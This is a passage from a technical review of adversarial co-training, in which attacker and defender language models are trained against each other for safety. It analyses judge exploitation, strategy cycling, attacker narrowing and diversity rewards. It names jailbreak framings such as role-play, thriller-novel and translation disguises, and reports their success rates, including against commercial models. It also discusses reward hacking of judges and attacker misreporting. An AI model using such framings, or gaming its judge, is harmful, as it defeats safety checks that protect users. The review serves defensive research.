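AdvGame's rewards rose when Paulus and colleagues replaced their 32-billion-parameter judge with a 7-billion-parameter one. They rose again when the judge scored responses one at a time, although the defender trained this way did much worse on outside tests. Higher rewards can therefore accompany a worse defender. These results don't prove that the judge was exploited, because rewards from different judges aren't directly comparable. The final AdvGame tests used GPT-4o, which wasn't used in training.

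Liu and colleagues give three arguments that Self-RedTeam's gains don't come only from exploiting the judge. In the most direct, they retrained the defender with Qwen3Guard in place of WildGuard. The new defender was at least as safe, although it answered slightly fewer harmless requests, so the gains are unlikely to depend on quirks of WildGuard.

Their next argument uses attacks that adapt to the defender. A classifier from the HarmBench project judged two of the attack methods and GPT-4o judged the third; neither judge was used in training. ASR fell in all nine combinations of attack method and Qwen model. This is good evidence that judges outside training also detect the improvement. But both judges are automatic, and people might disagree with them about a vague but useful hint in an otherwise cautious reply.

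The last argument is weaker. Liu and colleagues say that XSTest, StrongREJECT, DAN and OR-Bench use their own predefined labels and no guard model. Those labels can show whether a prompt is harmful, but something still has to judge whether the response is a refusal or a harmful answer. In their own description of the tests, a classifier does this. They also say that Self-RedTeam improved on all four, but the standard Llama model's rate of safe responses on StrongREJECT fell from 97.1% to 95.8%.

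### Training the judge as well

A fixed judge can also go out of date, because the attacker and defender keep producing text unlike its training data. *TriPlay-RL* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains the judge too. It updates the attacker, then the defender, then the judge, and repeats the cycle.

The judge sorts responses into three classes, and the defender receives −1 for an unsafe response, 0 for a plain refusal and 1 for a safe and helpful one. Unlike Self-RedTeam's rewards, these values match the assumptions of Liu and colleagues' safety theorem. The attacker receives a weighted total of its results against several defenders from different model families, with a bonus for preserving the original request's meaning and a penalty for attacks that resemble its earlier successes. Attacking several models at once should make it harder to exploit one defender's peculiarities.

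Tan and colleagues train the judge on prompts and responses from the other two stages. Several expert models vote on whether each response is safe, and another group votes on whether it is useful. The judge earns a reward for predicting the majority's label. It is a third player only in a loose sense, because its reward does not depend on which side wins.

Voting helps when the experts make different mistakes. If three experts each misjudge 10% of responses independently, the majority is wrong on 2.8%, but if all three misjudge the same responses, the majority is wrong on 10%.

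The judge's accuracy rose steadily on a test set of 3,000 examples. But Tan and colleagues kept only examples on which two automatic labelling methods agreed, so the set leaves out many of the hard cases. The responses also came from the ordinary Qwen3-8B model, so the test doesn't show how the judge handles responses from a defender trained to get favourable verdicts from it.

A judge not used in training gives better evidence about the attacker. Tan and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to score attacks on Qwen3-8B, and the 14-billion-parameter attacker's success rate rose from 21.8% to 67.8% over 16 cycles. An attacker that had only learned to fool its training judge would probably not have improved so much when scored by GPT-5.2. On JailbreakBench, a collection of harmful requests, the success rate of attacks on the defender of the same size fell from 31.5% to 4.6% over ten cycles, and the defender's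 scores on reasoning tests barely changed. Those tests don't measure how often it refuses harmless requests, which is a concern because all 200 requests used to start training were harmful.

The expert models stay fixed throughout. If most of them rate a dangerous response as safe and helpful, the judge learns to give it the top label, and the defender receives the full reward for producing it.

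## Can the two models go round in circles?

Co-training can keep both models changing without making the defender any safer. When the defender learns to resist one approach, the attacker switches to another. The defender adapts to the new approach but loses its resistance to the old one, so the attacker goes back to it. This cycling depends on non-transitive strategies, which have no overall ranking. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, each move beats one of the others and loses to the other.

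### Three styles against three defences

Suppose an attacker can use three styles (role-play, translation and technical jargon) and a defender can learn one of three defences. The table gives invented ASRs for each pairing.

| | Style 1 | Style 2 | Style 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence 1 | 10% | 60% | 30% |
| Defence 2 | 30% | 10% | 60% |
| Defence 3 | 60% | 30% | 10% |

If the attacker starts with style 1, the defender's best reply is defence 1, which cuts the ASR to 10%. The attacker then does best with style 2, which succeeds 60% of the time. The defender switches to defence 2, the attacker to style 3, and the defender to defence 3. Style 1 now works 60% of the time, so the attacker returns to it, and the cycle repeats for as long as each side makes its best reply.

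A developer who measures the attack success rate (ASR) after each defender update will get 10% every time. But an attacker free to choose its style would succeed 60% of the time against any of the three defences.

The defender can do better by picking a defence at random, with equal probability, for each request. Every attack style then faces ASRs of 10%, 30% and 60% equally often, so no attacker can average more than 33.3%. An attacker that mixes its styles evenly also gets 33.3% against any defence, so the two even mixtures are a Nash equilibrium. A strategy's exploitability is how much the best possible opponent could gain against it, compared with the equilibrium value. It is 26.7 percentage points for each single defence and zero for the even mixture.

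The 33.3% limit applies to a single attempt. An attacker that can try five times, with a fresh random choice of defence each time, would have an 87% chance of succeeding at least once.

### Why seeing the prompt should help

The defender reads the prompt before replying, so it moves second, and a player who moves second in rock-paper-scissors can always win. A defender that could treat each prompt separately would use defence 1 on style 1, defence 2 on style 2 and defence 3 on style 3. It would hold every style to 10%, and learning to resist one style would not weaken it against the others. The table can therefore describe a language model only if something links the model's responses to different prompts.

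Limited capacity seems an unlikely link, because a model with billions of weights probably has room for three defences. Capacity may matter more when training changes only a small adapter.

Spillover is more plausible, because an update that improves the response to a translated request may also change the response to a role-play. The change can also help, since a model that learns to detect the intention behind one disguise may detect it behind others. Cycling requires harmful spillover, and forgetting is a case of this over time. While the defender trains on style 2, it no longer trains on style 1, so any damage to its defence against style 1 goes uncorrected unless the developer replays old attacks.

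Over-refusal creates another trade-off, because a defender can easily resist an attack style by refusing every request written in it. Wen and colleagues trained one version of their defender on plain harmful requests with no attacker. Its ASR on WildJailbreak's disguised harmful prompts fell from 70.1% to 12.7%, but it answered only 49.6% of the disguised harmless ones, down from 99.2%. An attacker that also earns rewards for causing refusals could respond by disguising more harmless requests. If the defender then refused fewer disguised requests, the harmful ones would work again.

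This can happen even to a defender with unlimited capacity and perfect memory, if the prompt doesn't contain enough information. Suppose the attacker can write the same ambiguous question from a harmful seed or a harmless one, and the judge regards an ordinary answer to it as safe. MAGIC's rewards depend on the seed's label, so the defender earns the following:

| Seed behind the question | Defender refuses | Defender answers |
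|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Harmless | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Apart from its format reward, the attacker receives the negative of these amounts. If the defender refuses the question, the attacker gets more reward by using it for harmless seeds. The defender should then answer it, but once it does, the attacker gets more reward by using the question for harmful seeds, and refusing becomes the best reply again. The defender can't tell the two cases apart from the prompt, because the wording is identical. This cycle affects only questions that both kinds of seed can produce, so it can't explain large swings on plainly harmful requests.

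### What game theory predicts

Brown (1951), in *Iterative Solution of Games by Fictitious Play*, proposed a method in which each player repeatedly chooses the best reply to the average of the opponent's past moves. Robinson (1951), in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*, proved that the players' averages approach an equilibrium in any zero-sum game with finitely many strategies, but the moves may never settle. In the example above, the average over each complete cycle is exactly the even mixture, but the defender's current strategy always has an exploitability of 26.7 points.

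This matters because developers usually release the last model from a training run, while the guarantee applies to a random choice among all the past models. AdvGame averages the models' weights, which is different from choosing among them at random. The guarantee can fail altogether in general-sum games such as AdvGame's. *Some Topics in Two-Person Games* (Shapley, 1964) gives an example with three strategies for each player in which even the averages never settle.

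Real training changes a model gradually instead of jumping to a best reply, but the two models can still cycle. *Cycles in Adversarial Regularized Learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2018) studies players that shift their probabilities smoothly towards whatever has worked so far, with a regulariser, a term that stops a player from putting everything on one strategy too soon. The paper proves that in zero-sum games whose equilibrium uses every strategy, as in the example, play from almost every starting point keeps returning arbitrarily close to where it began. The result holds for many regularisers, but it assumes that training is continuous and that each player has direct control over its probabilities, which a neural network doesn't have.

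The drift penalty common in language-model training can stop a cycle because it keeps pulling each model towards a fixed reference. Suppose that in the three-by-three game both reference models mix their strategies evenly, and a harmful response costs the defender 1 point and earns the attacker 1. If each side in turn moves to its best mixture after the penalty, each reply multiplies a small departure from the even mixture by about

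$$\frac{0.145}{\beta}$$

where $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. The cycle therefore dies out if $\beta$ is above 0.145 and grows if it is below. Adjusted for the size of its rewards, Self-RedTeam's weight comes to only about 0.0025 on this scale, and MAGIC's is zero. With small training steps even a weak penalty would eventually damp the cycle, but it would do so slowly, so the penalties in these two methods offer little protection.

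#### Skill and match-ups

Most games reward overall skill as well as the right choice against a particular opponent. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, showed how to separate the two by splitting a game into a transitive part and a cyclic part. A similar split for attackers and defenders is

$$\text{ASR}(A,D)=c+s_A-s_D+m(A,D)$$

Here $c$ is the overall average, $s_A$ and $s_D$ measure the general skill of attacker $A$ and defender $D$, and $m$ is a match-up term that averages to zero for every attacker and every defender. If $m$ is always zero, the best attacker is the best against every defender, so the two models cannot go round in circles. In the three-by-three game every row and column averages 33.3%, so all the skill terms are zero and all the variation comes from $m$.

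Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) argued in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that many real games combine differences in skill with cycles of strategies that beat one another. If height represents skill and width represents the variety of strategies in these cycles, the game is widest in the middle. It narrows at the bottom, where weak players lose to almost everyone, and at the top, where there are few ways to play almost perfectly.

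If safety training has this shape, cycling should be worst among moderately good defenders. Once every attack success rate is close to zero, even a complete cycle could change it by only a few points. But these rates would have to include attacks that nobody has yet found.

*A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method for games with cycles, called policy-space response oracles. It keeps every strategy it has trained and repeats four steps:

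1. Play each stored attacker against each stored defender and record the results in a table.
2. Work out a mixture for each side from the table, for instance its equilibrium.
3. Train a new attacker against the defenders' mixture and a new defender against the attackers' mixture.
4. Add both to the collection.

If the collection in the three-by-three game contains only the first two styles and the first two defences, the equilibrium of that smaller game has an ASR of 24%, but a new attacker trained against the defenders' mixture would find style 3 and succeed 51% of the time. Once the collection contains all three styles and defences, the method reaches the even mixture, and no new attacker can succeed more than 33.3% of the time. A low ASR among stored models is therefore weak evidence of safety until someone has trained a new attacker against them.

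### The superhuman Go programs that lost

Go is the clearest case of self-play producing a very strong player with a serious weakness. KataGo, a program trained largely by self-play, plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) froze KataGo and trained an adversary purely to beat it. The adversary won more than 97% of games against KataGo running at superhuman settings.

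The adversary was not a strong Go player, but it beat KataGo by leading it into blunders that let the adversary capture a large group of stones. KataGo beats human amateurs, amateurs beat the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo, so the three form a non-transitive loop. Researchers call the main method a cyclic attack after the ring of stones on the board, not after this loop. The attack also worked against other strong programs, and human experts learned to carry it out without a computer's help.

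Later defences did not solve the problem. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested a version of KataGo trained on positions from the attack, another trained in repeated rounds against new adversaries, and a program with a different network design. Some resisted the known attacks, but newly trained adversaries beat all three. Training in repeated rounds is the closest equivalent to co-training, and it failed even though Go has fixed rules and the winner can be determined without error.

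Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the old one, so the defenders had mostly failed to generalise from the versions they had seen. This is different from cycling, which means returning to abandoned strategies. For language models, the Go results are good evidence that self-play can leave a large weakness unnoticed, but only weak evidence that training will cycle.

### What a cycle would look like

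Cross-evaluation can reveal a cycle that the current ASR hides. It tests attackers from one stage of training against defenders from another, using checkpoints, which are copies of the models saved along the way. If the three-by-three game ran for four rounds and someone saved both models after each defender update, the results would be:

| | Defender, round 1 | Defender, round 2 | Defender, round 3 | Defender, round 4 |
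|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker, round 1 | 10% | 30% | **60%** | 10% |
| Attacker, round 2 | 60% | 10% | 30% | **60%** |
| Attacker, round 3 | 30% | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| Attacker, round 4 | 10% | 30% | 60% | 10% |

The diagonal, where the attacker and defender come from the same round, stays at 10%. In the cells to its right, old attackers face newer defenders, and the bold figures show that defenders have lost resistance they once had. Forgetting alone could also produce high figures in those cells, but the pattern also repeats, with the fourth row identical to the first, which is a further sign of a cycle.

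If both sides improved steadily, the ASR would increase down each column as the attackers improved and decrease across each row as the defenders improved. The attackers would rank in the same order against every defender. In the cyclic run the order changes, with the first attacker doing worse than the second against the round 1 defender but better against the round 3 defender.

The spacing of the checkpoints also matters. If someone saved only rounds 1, 4 and 7 of the cyclic run, every cell would be 10%.

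### The published grids

Wen and colleagues cross-evaluated MAGIC's attackers and defenders from several stages of training, using 320 requests from HarmBench. The attacker improved in the early stages, and the defender adapted quickly. After that, it became increasingly difficult for the attacker to find attacks that worked. Wen and colleagues conclude that the game gradually stabilised and reached an equilibrium.

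The *DACE* grid, from November 2026, is more detailed. In each of ten rounds, the attacker trains for 15 steps and then the defender trains for 15. Between opponents from the same round, the ASR stayed between 1.56% and 3.44%. No attacker exceeded 1.88% against a defender from a later round. The ASR rose with the attacker's round against every defender and fell with the defender's round for every attacker. This pattern fits steady progress, without the large reversals in the cyclic example.

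If the grid uses HarmBench's 320 plain requests, its percentages correspond to between 5 and 11 successes, with 1.88% being 6. With so few successes, a measured rate of 1.88% is compatible with a true rate of about 4%. The grid therefore rules out a swing to 60% among these checkpoints, but not a cycle of one or two percentage points. DACE also replays old attacks to the defender and rewards its attacker for variety, so its grid is weak evidence about methods that do neither.

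Wallace and colleagues provide a third grid, for prompt injection. Their attacker started from an internal model trained to be helpful without refusing, and the defender was a smaller model from the GPT-5 series. Later attackers were better against almost every defender checkpoint, old or new, so the attacker seems to have gained new skills without losing old ones. During the run, its success rate dipped whenever the defender learned to resist an approach, then recovered as the attacker found another. Such dips would occur in a cycle as well as in steady progress, but the grid favours progress. Simple attacks appeared early in training and more complex ones only later, which also suggests progress.

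The same pattern held across generations of OpenAI's models. When Wallace and colleagues replayed attacks from GPT-Red's training on models it hadn't trained against, the attacks succeeded up to nearly twice as often on the earlier GPT-5 models. But when they trained an early version of the attacker against nine frozen defenders and tried the attacks that beat each one on the other eight, the attacks didn't always transfer. This means the defenders had different weaknesses, which is necessary for a cycle but not enough to produce one.

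### Attackers from outside the run

A grid from a single run includes only the attackers which that run produced, so it can't measure exploitability. Low figures may also mean that the attacker has become worse, for example by narrowing to a few kinds of attack that the defender already resists.

A separate test in *DACE* shows how much this matters by running attackers from both methods against both methods' defenders and against models that neither had trained with. Each attacker rewrote 600 plain harmful requests from WildJailbreak, and GPT-4o judged the results. The table gives some of the ASRs.

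| Attacker | Original Qwen2.5 7B | MAGIC's defender | DACE's defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 37.3% | 10.5% | 10.3% |
| MAGIC, step 150 | 54.5% | 7.7% | 4.0% |
| MAGIC, step 300 | 25.8% | 3.8% | 3.7% |
| DACE, step 150 | 81.2% | 15.0% | 4.5% |
| DACE, step 300 | 86.7% | 16.3% | 5.3% |

MAGIC's attacker became much weaker in the second half of training. By step 300 it did worse than the untrained model against every defender in the table and against the three other outside models in the test. Low attack success in a corner of MAGIC's grid could therefore reflect a weakened attacker as much as a robust defender.

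The figures also count against Wen and colleagues' claim of an equilibrium, because replacing the attacker from step 300 with the untrained model would have raised the ASR against MAGIC's defender from 3.8% to 10.5%. Wen and colleagues stopped training at step 200, so their attacker may be better than the one from step 300. The attacker from step 150 reached 7.7%, and chance could explain the difference between that and the untrained model's 10.5%. DACE's attacker reached 16.3%, higher than any of these, so MAGIC's defender was still open to attacks that its own attacker never found.

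The last column raises a similar doubt about DACE. Its final attacker is much stronger than the untrained model against the original Qwen model, and also stronger against MAGIC's defender. But against DACE's own defender, the trained attacker succeeds on only 5.3% of requests, while the untrained one succeeds on 10.3%. The difference is 30 of the 600 requests, which is too many to put down to chance.

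*DACE* interprets its own attacker's low figure as a sign of a stronger defence. That is partly right, because its defender also resists MAGIC's trained attackers better than MAGIC's defender does at step 150. But the two defenders perform about equally against the untrained attacker. DACE's defender seems to have learned most about the kinds of attack that co-training produces.

This reversal is direct evidence of non-transitivity between language models, although the researchers don't describe it in those terms. A cycle would also require the defender to become vulnerable to the trained attacker again after learning to resist the untrained model's attacks, and nobody has tested this. The researchers also don't report how faithfully the untrained model preserved the harmful requests, and answering a changed request is a less serious failure.

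Models from the same run may also be unusually well adapted to each other. Lanctot and colleagues measured this in a simple laser tag game by pairing players from separate runs with identical training conditions. Even on a small map, players lost about a third of their reward against opponents from another run. A fair grid for safety training would therefore include attackers from several runs with different random starts. *DACE* uses a single run for its cross-method test.

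How safe a model appears can depend heavily on which outside attacker is used to test it. *Active Attacks* (2025) retrains the target model after each round of attacks, which forces the attacker to look for new weaknesses. When attackers were tested against separately hardened targets, the attack success rate was 0.07% with an earlier method and 31.28% with the new one.

### Has anyone seen a language model cycle?

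Researchers can look for a cycle without a grid by tracking how successful attacks perform after the next defender update. In the three-by-three game, an attack style that has just succeeded 60% of the time becomes the worst choice as soon as the defender responds. If training cycled this quickly, attacks similar to recent successes should suddenly do badly.

Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, found the opposite. Tava trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen attacker, which wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests in every round. In the co-trained runs, the defender, a small Phi-4 model, learned from the successful attacks after every second round. Tava then matched each new attack with the most similar one written for the same request in the previous round. Attacks whose match had succeeded worked 10 to 15 percentage points more often than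 those whose match had failed. This advantage remained after the defender's updates and also appeared when the defender was frozen.

This is good evidence against fast cycling in that set-up. But each defender update used at most 64 pairs of responses to attacks and took about 12 small steps, so the defender may have changed too little to block the attacks that had just worked. A stronger defender update might have reversed the advantage. Tava also ran each condition only once, for 24 rounds, so a slower cycle that takes dozens of rounds is still possible.

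No published co-training run with language models appears to show a complete cycle, in which an attacker returns to a style it had abandoned because that style works again. The expectation that the models will cycle comes mostly from theory and from other kinds of model. Bullwinkel and colleagues compare their set-up to generative adversarial networks, where oscillation is a familiar problem, but they report that their own attackers failed by losing variety.

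Ma and colleagues come closest to reporting such cycles directly. They studied multi-turn conversations between attacking and defending models and found that the game had the spinning-top shape. They took this as confirmation that training needs a varied population of attackers, and their method combines fictitious play with a growing collection of models, much as Lanctot and colleagues' does. A spinning-top shape implies that some strategies beat one another in cycles, but two models trained in the ordinary way may not follow those cycles, since they may improve quickly enough to move past those strategies.

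## Does the attacker narrow to a few kinds of attack?

If one style of attack keeps earning rewards, training makes it more common until the attacker writes little else. The defender then practises against only a small part of what real users might send. This problem is called strategy collapse, and Perez and colleagues had already encountered it in 2022.

### Why rewards narrow the attacker

Suppose an attacker chooses among three styles and has a score for each, with a higher score meaning a higher probability. Averaged over many samples, a policy-gradient step changes the score of style $i$ in proportion to

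$$p_i\,(r_i-\bar r)$$

where $p_i$ is how often the attacker uses the style, $r_i$ is how often the style succeeds, and $\bar r$ is the average success rate of all its attacks. The table uses invented figures, which give an average of 50%.

| Style | How often the attacker uses it | How often it succeeds | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 60% | 60% | +0.06 |
| Translation | 10% | 80% | +0.03 |
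| Technical jargon | 30% | 20% | −0.09 |

Translation works best, but the score for role-play rises twice as fast because the attacker writes six times as many role-plays. With exact updates, translation would eventually overtake role-play. But a real attacker learns from a small random sample of its own attacks, so it may almost stop writing translations before then. If it stops completely, it gets no rewards for translations, and training can't bring them back.

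The drift penalty offers some protection against narrowing. Against a fixed defender, the optimal attacker's odds of using one style over another are its original odds times $e^{\Delta/\beta}$, where $\Delta$ is the difference in reward between the styles and $\beta$ is the penalty's weight. With a weight of 0.1, a style that earns 0.2 more becomes about 7 times as common relative to the other. With Self-RedTeam's weight of 0.01, the factor is nearly 500 million. A light penalty therefore preserves variety only among styles that work almost equally well.

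A defender that learns can reverse the narrowing. If it learns to resist role-play, so that those attacks succeed only 10% of the time, the changes in the example become −0.06 for role-play and +0.06 for translation. The attacker then shifts away from role-play, its most common style, as long as it still writes some translations.

### Wording, meaning and strategy

Researchers measure the variety of attacks at three levels, and an attacker can look varied at one while repeating itself at another.

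Self-BLEU is a common measure of repeated wording, with higher scores meaning more repetition. It compares each attack with the others and scores how many short word sequences they share. An attacker that always writes role-plays can still get a low score by changing the characters and the setting.

To measure how much the attacks vary in meaning, researchers use a separate model to turn each attack into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They then average the similarity over pairs of attacks. Varied seeds can make the attacks look more varied than they are, because role-plays about fraud and about weapons differ in meaning even if they use the same disguise. Comparing only attacks written for the same seed avoids this problem.

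For strategy, a person or a classifier sorts the attacks into categories. If a share $p_i$ of the attacks falls into category $i$, the entropy is

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i$$

The entropy $H$ of the attack categories is zero when every attack belongs to one category and highest when the attacks are spread evenly. $e^H$ is the effective number of strategies. It equals 10 for an attacker that uses ten strategies equally often, but only about 1.7 for one that uses a single strategy 90% of the time and divides the rest evenly among the other nine. Both measures depend on the list of categories, since a broad category such as role-play can hide a lot of variety.

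### Does a moving defender help?

Liu and colleagues compared Self-RedTeam's attacker with one trained by reinforcement learning against a fixed defender. They had GPT-4o sort the attacks into 35 tactics, using a list from the project that produced WildJailbreak. Against the fixed defender, 86.3% of the attacks used one tactic. Under self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30%, and the effective number of strategies was 4.6 instead of 1.9.

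The attacks from self-play were also 17.8% more diverse in meaning, as measured by embedding similarity. The attacker with the fixed opponent kept returning to a few subjects, such as disinformation campaigns, even when its seeds were about something else. Self-RedTeam's faithfulness reward doesn't prevent this, because an attacker that turns a request about theft into one about disinformation still has a request labeled harmful, so it still gets the reward.

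These results support the idea that a defender that keeps learning stops the attacker from settling on one approach, but the opponent is not the only difference in the comparison. Under self-play, the attacker's weights also learn to defend, which could affect the attacks directly. Liu and colleagues also found that self-play without private reasoning gave the least varied attacks of all the versions they compared, even though its defender was learning too, so a learning defender was not enough by itself to keep the attacks varied.

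Even 4.6 strategies is a small share of the 35 on the list. These measures also count failed attacks, so an attacker can score well by trying many kinds of attack that don't work. The 7-billion-parameter Self-RedTeam attacker, for instance, rarely succeeded in La Malfa and colleagues' tests.

Liu and colleagues also use perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text, as evidence that the attacks were new. The original model's perplexity was 8.6 on attacks from the attacker with the fixed opponent and 24.7 on attacks from self-play, so self-play had moved further from the original model's typical output. But awkward or confused writing also raises perplexity, so the higher figure doesn't show that the new attacks were good.

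### Two remedies that failed

Bullwinkel and colleagues report a less encouraging result with AdvGRPO, where attackers tended to settle on a narrow set of framings, including during co-training. To study the problem in detail, they trained three 14-billion-parameter Qwen attackers for 200 steps against a fixed GPT-4.1. One attacker had no remedy for the narrowing, and the other two each had an adjustment meant to preserve token entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about its next token.

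One adjustment was an entropy bonus, which rewards the attacker for making the first five tokens of an attack less predictable, since the choice of strategy tends to show there. The bonus grows when attacks receive little reward. The other adjustment, on-policy entropy-flow optimisation, changes the training updates without adding a reward. It estimates which parts of an update would raise entropy and which would lower it, then rescales them so that the two effects cancel.

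Each attacker then wrote eight attacks for every harmful request in a test set.

| | No remedy | Entropy bonus | Entropy balancing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR against GPT-4.1 | 83.9% | 73.4% | 83.8% |
| Self-BLEU (lower is more varied) | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Embedding distance (higher is more varied) | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Token entropy after training | 1.02 | 1.60 | 1.17 |

The bonus made the attacks' wording more varied and their meaning slightly more so, but it lowered the attack success rate by about ten percentage points. It was also hard to tune. Raising its maximum strength from 0.1 to 0.15 made the attacker write incoherent text. Entropy balancing did no harm but made little difference, partly because the updates were already close to balanced.

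Bullwinkel and colleagues read samples of the attacks and found that the attacker nearly always presented the request as part of a thriller or crime novel, both without a remedy and with entropy balancing. With the bonus, the attacker also used documentaries, screenplays and training courses, which are still fictional or professional settings for the same request.

Token entropy is a poor measure of how varied an attacker's strategies are. Entropy adds up over a text, so a 100-token attack with an average entropy of 1.02 nats per token has a total of about 102 nats. An even choice among ten strategies accounts for only $\ln 10$, or about 2.3 nats. An attacker can therefore settle on a single strategy while its total entropy hardly changes, because most of the entropy comes from names, places and phrasing.

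These figures come from attackers with a fixed opponent, so they agree with what Liu and colleagues found in that setting. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that the attacker also narrows in co-training, but they give no comparable measurement. The attacker's head start in their procedure is a likely cause, because the attacker may already have settled on a few framings when co-training begins. If it has nearly stopped using other approaches, changes in the defender can do little to revive them.

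Bullwinkel and colleagues kept the defender checkpoint from when the attack reward levelled off, because further training risked fitting the defender to a narrow set of attacks. They also suggest that narrow attacks explain the defender's weaker results on DAN, a collection of jailbreaks that people had shared online. With the larger attacker, co-training cut the ASR on DAN from 39.3% to 24.0%, a much smaller fall than on WildJailbreak. The explanation is plausible, but they did not check this by training a defender against a more varied attacker.

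### When the attacker stops working

An attacker that has stopped improving can make its defender look safe. The clearest evidence comes from the cross-method test in *DACE*, which included the original Qwen2.5 7B and three other outside models. The table gives the attack success rates for each.

| Attacker | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
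| Untrained model | 24.7% | 37.3% | 25.0% | 46.8% | 33.5% |
| MAGIC, step 150 | 29.5% | 54.5% | 33.2% | 58.3% | 43.9% |
| MAGIC, step 300 | 6.7% | 25.8% | 13.3% | 11.5% | 14.3% |
| DACE, step 150 | 59.8% | 81.2% | 43.3% | 69.5% | 63.5% |
| DACE, step 300 | 65.0% | 86.7% | 45.7% | 73.5% | 67.7% |

MAGIC's attacker got worse against all four models in the second half of training, while DACE's kept improving. The paper calls all four models unseen, which is not quite accurate for Qwen2.5 7B because both methods' defenders started from it. The pattern is the same on the other three.

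The ASR of MAGIC's attacker against MAGIC's own trained defender halved between the same two steps. The test used one copy of that defender throughout, so the ASR fell only because the attacker got worse. During training, a developer could easily mistake such a fall for an improvement in the defender. Testing each saved attacker against a fixed outside model would distinguish the two, since the success rate there should fall only if the attacker gets worse.

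*DACE* attributes the contrast to its attacker's wider range of strategies. But the two methods' attackers also imitate different examples before reinforcement learning, and these examples seem to matter. Without that warm-up, DACE's attacker averaged 52.7% on the four models and MAGIC's averaged 47.3%, a much smaller gap than with the warm-up. Nobody has run the transfer test on a DACE attacker trained without the reward for variety, so the test can't show how much that reward contributes.

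Six of *DACE*'s nine authors had also worked on MAGIC, which raises a question about the paper's independence. They know the older method well, and when they retrained it, the defender's scores came within one percentage point of the published ones. But that check didn't cover the attacker, whose decline was seen in a single run and has not yet been reproduced by another group.

A further test targeted two large commercial models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. With one prompt per request, DACE's attacker succeeded on 1.9% of requests against Claude and 3.8% against GPT-5.5, compared with 0% and 1.9% for the untrained attacker. The researchers then used each attacker within four automated search methods that try many prompts. DACE's attacker beat the untrained one with every method against both models. With the most successful method, it reached 15.0% against Claude and 20.9% against GPT-5.5.

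The paper argues that the larger gap under search shows that the attacker has a broad range of strategies, because a single memorised trick would help a search little. But more attempts would widen the gap between any two attackers with low success rates, whether or not one is more varied. In relative terms, DACE's advantage on GPT-5.5 was smaller under three of the four searches than with a single prompt. The results show that the attacker's skill carries over to very different models, but they don't show that variety is the reason.

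### A reward for empty cells

TriPlay-RL penalizes repetition in the text, so an attacker can avoid the penalty by rewording the same idea. DACE rewards variety in strategy directly. It uses a grid of 120 cells, each combining one of 12 categories of risk (such as violent crime, privacy and elections) with one of 10 styles (such as slang, role-play, misspellings and hypotheticals).

The attacker reasons, names the cell it has chosen, and then writes the attack. An archive stores the attacks that succeed, with their cells, and also supplies old attacks for the defender's training. If $H(\mathcal{A})$ is the entropy of the archive $\mathcal{A}$ over the grid, the reward for a new attack $x$ is

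$$R_{\text{div}}(x)=\max\left(0,\;\frac{H(\mathcal{A}\cup\{x\})-H(\mathcal{A})}{\max_{b}\big[H(\mathcal{A}\cup\{x_b\})-H(\mathcal{A})\big]}\right)$$

where $x_b$ is an imaginary attack in cell $b$. The top of the fraction is the entropy that the new attack would add. The bottom is the most that any single attack could add, so the reward runs from 0 to 1. (The full formula also adds a tiny constant to prevent division by zero.)

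Suppose the grid had only four cells and the archive held ten attacks. A new attack would earn the following:

| Cell | Attacks in the archive | Change in entropy | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 6 | −0.038 | 0 |
| Slang | 3 | +0.019 | 0.08 |
| Hypotheticals | 1 | +0.097 | 0.43 |
| Misspellings | 0 | +0.223 | 1 |

Dividing by the best possible gain matters more as the archive grows. With 1,000 attacks in the same proportions, a misspelling attack would add only 0.007 to the entropy but still earn a reward of 1. Without the division, the reward would shrink toward zero during training.

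A successful attack receives the full coverage reward, and a failed one receives half. An attack succeeds if it draws a harmful response from a harmful seed or a refusal from a harmless one. DACE uses GRPO, so when the defender resists every rewrite of a seed, the main rewards provide no training signal for the attacker. The halved coverage reward still provides one because it is higher for rewrites in emptier cells.

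This may help explain why DACE's attacker kept improving after its defender had become hard to beat. A drawback is that failed attacks never enter the archive, so if the defender blocks every attack in a cell, the cell stays empty and the attacker keeps earning half the reward for hopeless attempts there.

The attacker could also cheat by naming a rare cell and then writing its usual kind of attack. To check, the researchers had a separate classifier label 4,000 attacks at each of three points in training. The classifier's labels matched the attacker's on both risk and style for 94.2% of attacks at step 100 and 95.3% at step 300. Agreement didn't fall as training went on, and the mismatched attacks earned no more coverage reward than the others. This is good evidence that the attacker didn't learn to misreport its strategy on a large scale.

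### How much variety did the reward add?

In the last 15 steps of training, DACE's attacks covered 88% of the grid's 120 cells and MAGIC's covered 46%. The entropies of their attacks across the grid were much closer, at 3.46 for DACE and 3.38 for MAGIC, compared with 4.79 for an even spread over all the cells. These entropies are equivalent to an even spread over about 32 cells for DACE and 29 for MAGIC. DACE's attacker reached about 50 more cells than MAGIC's, but it can't have put many attacks in them.

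Coverage exaggerates the difference because a single attack can fill a cell. It is also sensitive to labelling mistakes. A mismatch rate of 4.7% means about 190 mismatches in 4,000 attacks, and the researchers say these were spread roughly evenly over the grid. If they fell at random, the mismatches alone would be expected to fill about 95 of the 120 cells.

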